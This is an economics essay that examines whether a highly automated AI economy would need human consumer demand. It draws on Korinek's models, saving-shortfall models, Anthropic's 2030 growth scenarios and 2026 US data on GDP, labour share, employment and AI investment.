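*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI economy would need no human customers. On this view, demand is worthless to a seller unless the buyer offers something in return. Lions would eat any food they were given, but feeding them would not make a farmer rich. AI companies could trade with one another, since they consume energy as people consume food and can do work in exchange. The ultimate good in such an economy would be growth, as each company tried to acquire more land and resources.

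The lion example is right for an economy at full capacity, where owners who fund a universal income give up goods they could have used, but it is wrong for a slump. Kalecki considered an economy with idle workers and machines, in which the government taxes capital and gives the proceeds to the unemployed. If the government collects 10 and the unemployed spend it, firms' profits before tax rise by 10. Owners therefore have as much left after tax as before, and the unemployed have goods that nobody would otherwise have produced.

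Trade between AI companies also adds less to GDP than its total value, because GDP counts only final output. The electricity a company buys to run its servers is a cost of production, like the flour a bakery buys. Only the new servers, power stations and factories would count as final output. An economy whose sole purpose was growth would therefore invest nearly everything it produced. If output per unit of capital (A) were 0.4 a year and the depreciation rate (δ) were 0.05, it would grow by almost 35 per cent a year.

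Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, gives the idea a more formal basis. Economists usually say that people consume and firms invest in machines. Korinek treats the two alike: both people and machines absorb spending that maintains, improves or multiplies them, and both supply services in return. All output goes to one or the other:

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Here Xʰ is what people absorb and Xᵐ is what machines absorb. The equation allows Xʰ to be zero, so an economy of machines alone is feasible. The machines would not have to be conscious or enjoy anything.

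In Korinek's more recent picture, a human economy exists alongside an AI economy, which contains all production of AI and buys energy, chips and other inputs from the human economy. The two could grow at very different rates. Because the things machines need become cheaper faster than the things people need, growth would look much faster when adjusted for the prices of what machines need. Measured growth in total GDP would fall in between, depending on how much weight the statistics gave to each economy's products.

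The usual objection to the idea that trade among AI firms could replace consumers is that somebody must still want what the firms produce. Today's investors expect customers outside the AI industry to pay them eventually, so the objection is a good reason to doubt that this could happen in the next few years. It is weaker over the long run, because the people who want the output may be few and may want something other than consumption, such as wealth, power or a city on Mars.

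Owners who reinvest more would also gain a growing share of the machines. Suppose that 99 per cent of machines belong to people who reinvest 25 per cent of their machines' output, and 1 per cent to people who reinvest 75 per cent. In the fully automated economy above, the first group's stock of machines would grow by 5 per cent a year and the second group's by 25 per cent. After about 26 years the second group would own half of all machines, and the economy's growth rate would keep rising towards 25 per cent. A few owners with unlimited ambitions could therefore be enough to sustain growth, unless governments taxed them or the machines ran out of profitable uses.

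People could still do badly in such an economy. cousin_it compares them to the native creatures in the video game *Factorio*, who have nothing to offer a factory owner in exchange for the water the factory uses. In Korinek's model, machines benefit people if they are productive enough, but less productive machines compete with people for land, energy and other resources that nobody can reproduce. Korinek suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some property rights for humans. These measures would protect people from poverty, but the economy could grow without them.

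### When saving runs short

The demand argument assumes that the owners of machines save too much. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, models the opposite problem, in which lower wages leave young people with too little to save and capital runs short.

As Imas explains, at first longer-lasting software makes programmers more valuable, because their work stays useful for years. But once a large stock of old code exists, firms need little new code. Programmers move into personal services, which only people can provide in this model, and push down wages there too. In the simulation where the economy ends up smaller than it began, wages fall by 25 per cent.

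A shortage of saving arises in this model because the owners of capital are retired and spend everything they have, whereas the demand argument depends on owners spending little. In the fully automated economy above, capital shrinks only if owners save less than δ/A, or 12.5 per cent, of their income before depreciation. American evidence suggests that the richest households save much more than that, though part of that saving is the rising value of their shares. A shortage of saving is more likely where pension savers own most of the capital and draw it down.

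*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds in a related model that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low and when people readily switch from human services to automated goods. In some cases a small improvement does harm but a large one brings lasting gains. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) similarly finds that automating junior jobs lowers long-run output if it saves firms little. If AI takes over those jobs, fewer people choose careers that require long experience, and the economy later lacks experts.

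Fast enough progress may therefore escape the problem. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this happens. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and multiplied like capital. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the owners of machines and artificial labour save enough to cover the full cost of continuing it, including replacing worn-out equipment and extending automation to new tasks.

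For example, suppose an economy produces 100, of which 30 goes to the owners of physical capital, 20 to the owners of artificial labour and 50 to workers. Owners save half their income, or 25, and workers save 5 per cent of theirs, or 2.5. If it costs 27 to continue automating, owners' savings fall short by 2, which must come from workers' savings. Now suppose that further automation shifts 10 of income from workers to the owners of artificial labour and raises the cost to 29. Owners then save 30, so automation can continue without workers' savings.

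Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. If output in the example fell by 2 per cent and income shares stayed at their new level, owners would still save 29.4. Breakaway therefore does not prove that automation is productive. It can happen long before machines do every task. It can also fail to happen when they do nearly all of them, because the last tasks may be expensive to automate. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1 per cent of all tasks costs five times as much when a tenth of tasks are still to be automated as when half are.

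Workers' income need not disappear after breakaway. Adding artificial labour raises total wages unless it replaces people very easily. In Edhan and Hellman's production function, if capital earns a third of income, total wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3 and fall when it is above 3. Many jobs could also survive because each combines several tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks and a job needs ten tasks chosen at random, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them still needs a person.

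Edhan and Hellman's model convincingly answers Benzell and colleagues, but it only partly answers the demand argument. In the model, machines and workers are always fully used, and more saving always makes more investment affordable. It therefore shows when automation can continue without workers' savings, but whether it can continue without their spending depends on why the owners invest.

### How much can people want?

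Owners who save may do so because they already have everything they want. To illustrate the danger, Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each per day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so total demand is 200 items a day, even though the machines could produce 10,000. Nobody builds more machines, because no one would buy the extra output.

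But the island's workers want more food and lack the money to buy it. If everyone had enough, output would stop growing because nobody needed more, and the lack of growth would do no harm. In the parable, only the owners have enough, and transferring income to the workers would put the machines back to work.

It also limits the owners to two goods. The price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much. Lighting became a tiny part of the economy, and people spent the savings on other things. Demand for nearly every good eventually levels off in this way, so total demand keeps growing only if new goods keep appearing.

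The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that there would be no such problem, because people will want the remarkable new products and falling prices will make their cash worth more. He also asks where AI firms' revenue could come from if most people could not afford their products. His point about new products is strong for anyone who has money, but the other two are weaker, because falling prices also make debts harder to repay and revenue can come from other firms. In an economy that invests 75 per cent of its output, the buyers of machines provide three quarters of final sales.

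The very rich have found ways to spend almost any amount. Jeff Bezos has put billions of dollars he made from Amazon into the rocket company Blue Origin. One such project can use more labour and machinery than building thousands of mansions. Rich people can also give their money to others who will spend it. Total spending would stall only if nearly all of them ran out of projects to fund and heirs or causes to give to at the same time.

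Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that richer people care less about ordinary goods and more about relationships, status and exclusivity, and that this will bring back jobs for people. The effect on growth depends on what they buy, because some of what they want cannot add much to output. Money paid to a private teacher or a live musician is income for a worker, who will probably spend most of it. But if two billionaires bid against each other for the same stretch of coast, the price rises and nobody produces anything new. The seller then faces the same choice of whether to spend the money.

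## Growth forecasts and the evidence so far

Forecasts of growth from AI range from almost no change to more than 20 per cent a year, and nearly all of them are about what the economy could produce. At the low end, the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. A more typical figure, from Tom Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), is just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after most businesses adopt AI. At the high end, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* presents simulations in which growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks.

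A productivity forecast becomes a growth forecast only if people whose time AI saves find other work and somebody buys what they produce.

### The Anthropic scenarios

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30 per cent, more than doubles productivity on those tasks, and creates no new tasks for people.

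| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
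| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cognitive workers here are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. The three paths hardly differ until the end of 2027, so current data cannot show which one the economy is following.

In this model, lost wages do not reduce spending, and firms can sell whatever they produce. Unemployment rises because office workers who lose their jobs are slow to find work in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore cannot produce a slump in which layoffs weaken demand and lead to more layoffs.

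In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI, and owners receive nearly all the extra income. Suppose again that workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners 50 per cent. If GDP without AI is 100, consumption is 77 and other spending is 23. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132 and consumption is 93, so other spending has to be 39, which is 70 per cent higher than without AI.

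The scenario implies even more investment than that, because the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output at the start and 5 per cent of it wears out each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, firms would have to invest more than half of GDP, on average, between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The same calculation gives about 28 per cent in the substantial scenario and 18 per cent without AI, which is close to the current share.

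On these figures, an economy growing by 15 per cent a year would have too much demand. Households would have to consume far less than they do now, or the country would have to borrow heavily from abroad. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving decisions, but they test what happens if capital is harder to add. With the least flexible supply of capital they consider, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent above the path without AI, instead of 32 per cent, and the average wage is 9 per cent below its level on that path. Too little saving is therefore a more immediate objection to this scenario than too few customers, although firms would invest this much only if they expected to sell the output.

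Growth could exceed the extreme scenario. The model covers only cognitive tasks, and physical work continues to hold back research, so it cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues describe. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030. The typical respondent's answers imply growth of about 5 per cent a year, close to the substantial scenario.

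### Why Moll and Imas expect less

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent a year "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that they are not making a forecast. They point out that even growth of 4.7 per cent a year would double the economy in 15 years.

Moll has also bet, with Andrew Ho, that American GDP per person will not rise by 15 per cent or more within any year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). They stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At these odds, Moll and Ho can expect to make money as long as the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent, so the bet alone does not show that they consider it extremely unlikely.

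Most of Moll and Imas's reasons for doubting double-digit growth concern supply. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, including messy jobs and work that needs scarce materials. AI would also have to speed up research dramatically, without causing cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.

Demand could limit growth from AI in two ways. First, total spending could be too low if people don't buy the output or firms don't invest to produce it. Second, people could spend their money on personal care or human company, where output grows slowly, rather than on the things AI makes cheap. Growth would then be slow even if total spending were high enough to employ everyone.

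Moll and Imas's last reason is that GDP may not capture all the benefits of AI. They argue that double-digit growth requires every one of their conditions to hold, so they could drop the condition that there be buyers and still expect growth below 10 per cent. Their baseline is therefore weak evidence that demand will limit growth.

### How cheap goods lose weight in GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting each product's output growth by its share of spending. A product that becomes cheap can therefore stop contributing much to GDP growth, even while its output rises rapidly.

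Suppose AI services account for 20 per cent of spending. Their output grows by 50 per cent a year and their price halves every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent a year at constant prices:

| Year | AI services' share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.5% |

The result depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If they bought three times as much every time the price halved, AI services would take up a growing share of spending and GDP growth would speed up.

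The smaller weight correctly reflects that when light costs almost nothing, another hour of it is worth very little to most people. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, the economist Diane Coyle points out that electricity generation is only about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent, although the modern economy could not exist without them. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while human relationships and trust become more valuable.

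Coyle also criticises the Anthropic scenarios for looking only at supply. In Coyle's view, almost all economic studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity, and few consider what people will want the extra output for. This is a fair account of how Korinek and colleagues treat buyers, but their model includes part of the effect that Coyle describes. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a task that AI makes cheap accounts for a smaller share of costs.

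The criticism also differs from the argument about wages and saving, because it would apply even if workers kept their full share of income and spent all of it. The history of electricity and printing shows only that a cheap technology becomes a small part of the economy. If AI also sped up research and physical work, the rest of the economy could grow quickly too.

GDP also contains measurement errors. It leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home with AI, such as getting free advice they would once have paid for. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) adds that firms often record the cost of training AI models as a running expense instead of an investment. In the IMF's view, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it includes huge spending on equipment, but it can also understate wider productivity gains. Slow measured growth would therefore not prove that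 demand was weak, and idle factories and rising unemployment would be better evidence.

### Total spending in 2026

If spending were falling short of capacity, sales would grow more slowly than firms had planned, and firms would cut production. The United States showed no sign of this in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the second quarter, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Chinn (2026) reports in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that spending by American households and firms, excluding changes in stocks, grew faster, at 5.8 per cent.

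One strong quarter is limited evidence because growth has been uneven. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. According to early estimates, GDP and private spending both grew by 2.9 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026. The spending figure combines consumption with investment, so it cannot show whether household spending alone would have kept the economy growing.

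### The labour share and consumption

If the demand argument is right, both the labour share and the ratio of consumption to output will fall. The American labour share fell by almost one percentage point in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is about the average yearly fall in Anthropic's substantial scenario, although most of that scenario's fall comes after 2027.

Automation is only one possible cause of the decline in the labour share. Wages often lag behind when output speeds up, which lowers the share for a while. At non-financial companies, the labour share rose in 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI more quickly. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the profit share of these companies' income had risen by about 5 percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, when shortages allowed them to raise prices. Workers regained 2 of those points over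 the next two years.

Consumption has not weakened as the argument would predict. Aldasoro and colleagues find that this is partly because rising share prices have supported spending by households that own shares. Chen cites estimates that high earners already account for about half or more of American consumer spending. Total consumption can therefore remain strong while many other households spend less. A shortfall caused by lower wages would probably appear first in the spending of people who own few shares.

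The rise in share prices during the AI boom has had a modest effect on American GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the American economy would look without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, and the rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6 per cent.

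For comparison, a one-point fall in the labour share of American business would lower consumption by about 0.3 per cent of GDP. This estimate uses the 95 and 50 per cent spending rates and counts business as three quarters of the economy. The rise in share prices may therefore have offset about one year's fall in the labour share.

A fall in share prices would remove this support. The Economic Policy Institute uses a standard estimate that households spend about 2 cents less for every dollar they lose in the stock market. If share prices fell by a quarter, bringing them nearer to their usual level relative to profits, households would lose about $10 trillion and cut their spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Such a fall in consumption could look like the result of automation even if it happened because AI had earned less than investors expected.

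### Jobs in exposed occupations

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear difference in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how many lost jobs these studies could have missed.

The calculation starts from surveys of AI use at work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Each hour of AI use therefore saved roughly 0.36 hours. If employers turned all of this saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 3.6 per cent more in one occupation than in another where AI use took up 10 percentage points less of working time.

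Meng and Chen then re-estimated two of the comparisons with official survey data. The first, based on work by the Budget Lab, rules out only extra job losses above about 3.9 per cent. The second rules out losses above 4.5 per cent, but losses would reach only 3.5 per cent if all the saved time were converted into job cuts. Both results are therefore compatible with full conversion, and also with no job losses at all.

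The result depends on strong assumptions, such as that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results. But their main point is convincing. The absence of a clear effect shows little when people use AI for only about a twentieth of their working time.

Even if employers had turned all the time saved by AI so far into job cuts, the effect on total spending would have been small. Workers would have lost at most 2.2 per cent of their wages, or about 1.3 per cent of GDP. At the spending rates used above, moving that income to owners would have lowered consumption by about 0.6 per cent of GDP. AI use has been too limited to test what would happen if most wages disappeared.

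Comparisons between occupations would also miss much of a demand shortfall. If office workers lost their jobs and stopped going to restaurants, waiters would lose theirs too. Employment would fall in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and the difference between them might barely change. In the Anthropic model, which has no demand shortfall, employment rises in the occupations that AI does not affect, by 4.6 per cent in the substantial scenario. Falling employment among waiters and builders would therefore be better evidence of weak demand than falling employment among programmers.

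The overall US unemployment rate is not yet consistent with a shortfall in demand. Furman says the economy is already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, and estimates that the AI boom has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Elsewhere, however, Aldasoro and colleagues report that unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries well prepared to use AI, and did not rise in less prepared countries. But prepared countries also tend to be richer, and their economies may have slowed for other reasons.

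The clearest declines in employment are among young workers. Meng and Chen cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that finds a 19 per cent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was in use. Another study finds a 12.4 per cent decline among people aged 22 to 24 and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Young workers in similar jobs also fared worse around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so slow hiring could explain some of the recent decline. These workers are too few and too poorly paid for their lost wages to noticeably reduce national spending.

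### Interest rates and other investment

A lasting spending shortfall would push inflation below the central bank's target and real interest rates towards their lower bound. Neither is happening in the United States. Furman reports that inflation is above the Federal Reserve's target and that extra demand from the AI boom tends to raise interest rates.

High interest rates do not prove that consumers are spending enough. Strong investment alone can raise rates, and expensive energy and government borrowing may also have pushed them up. High rates also do not rule out a later demand bottleneck, because the natural rate of interest rises at first in the BIS scenario too.

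Investment outside AI looks much weaker. Excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, private investment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Adjusted for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent over the past year, and factory construction by 22 per cent.

Firms would cut investment in this way if they expected few customers, but also if higher interest rates made buildings too expensive, which is how Furman expects the AI boom to affect other sectors. The Economic Policy Institute also blames uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the independence of the Federal Reserve. Weak sales would normally bring lower interest rates, so these other explanations fit the current data better.

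### How long AI investment can hide weak consumption

Technology firms are expanding their investment plans, whereas they would be cutting them if consumer demand were already limiting the AI industry. Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, more than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centres and factories that make computing equipment at only 0.8 per cent. Estimates vary so much partly because official statistics have no separate category for AI investment.

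Much of this money supports production abroad. Firms are spending about 1.3 per cent of GDP more than they would have on the earlier trend, and roughly 1 percentage point of that pays for imported equipment. Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks* reports a similar pattern in estimates by Federal Reserve economists for the first quarter of 2026. AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 per cent, but net imports of computers and their parts subtracted 0.45 points. These imports are output for the countries that make them, so the boom supports global demand more than its effect on American GDP suggests. Countries such as South Korea have also gained from higher prices for their chips.

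Strong investment does not necessarily mean that AI firms have found enough customers, because borrowing lets them keep investing for some time before revenue catches up. They increasingly fund investment this way. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI firms raised $243 billion by issuing bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023.

An investment boom can hide weak consumption for years, as it did in China. Suppose consumption is 70 per cent of the world's output and grows by only 1 per cent a year, while AI investment is 2.5 per cent of output and grows by 50 per cent, and all other spending is constant. Total output still grows by about 2 per cent. Even if AI investment then only stays at its new level, growth drops to about 0.7 per cent. To add the same amount to growth each year for five years, AI investment would have to rise to about 8 per cent of output.

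The industry expects large increases, but smaller than this. Aldasoro and colleagues cite projections that global AI investment will rise from $500 billion a year to $3–4 trillion by 2030. That would add a little over half a percentage point to world growth each year. This would be enough to hide a gradual weakening of consumption until the end of the decade, but not a sudden fall.

Economists disagree about what would happen if the boom ended sooner. In Furman's simulation, losing AI investment and the related stock market gains would lower American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not cause a recession. The Economic Policy Institute, rounding its estimates up, puts the boom's contribution at almost 1 per cent of GDP over a year and warns that losing it quickly could be nearly enough to cause a recession.

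The end of the boom would also test the demand argument better than the boom does. If interest rates then fell and households and other firms spent more, AI investment had probably been crowding out their spending. If spending stayed weak despite low interest rates, and workers' share of income was still falling, the case for a lasting shortfall in demand would be much stronger.
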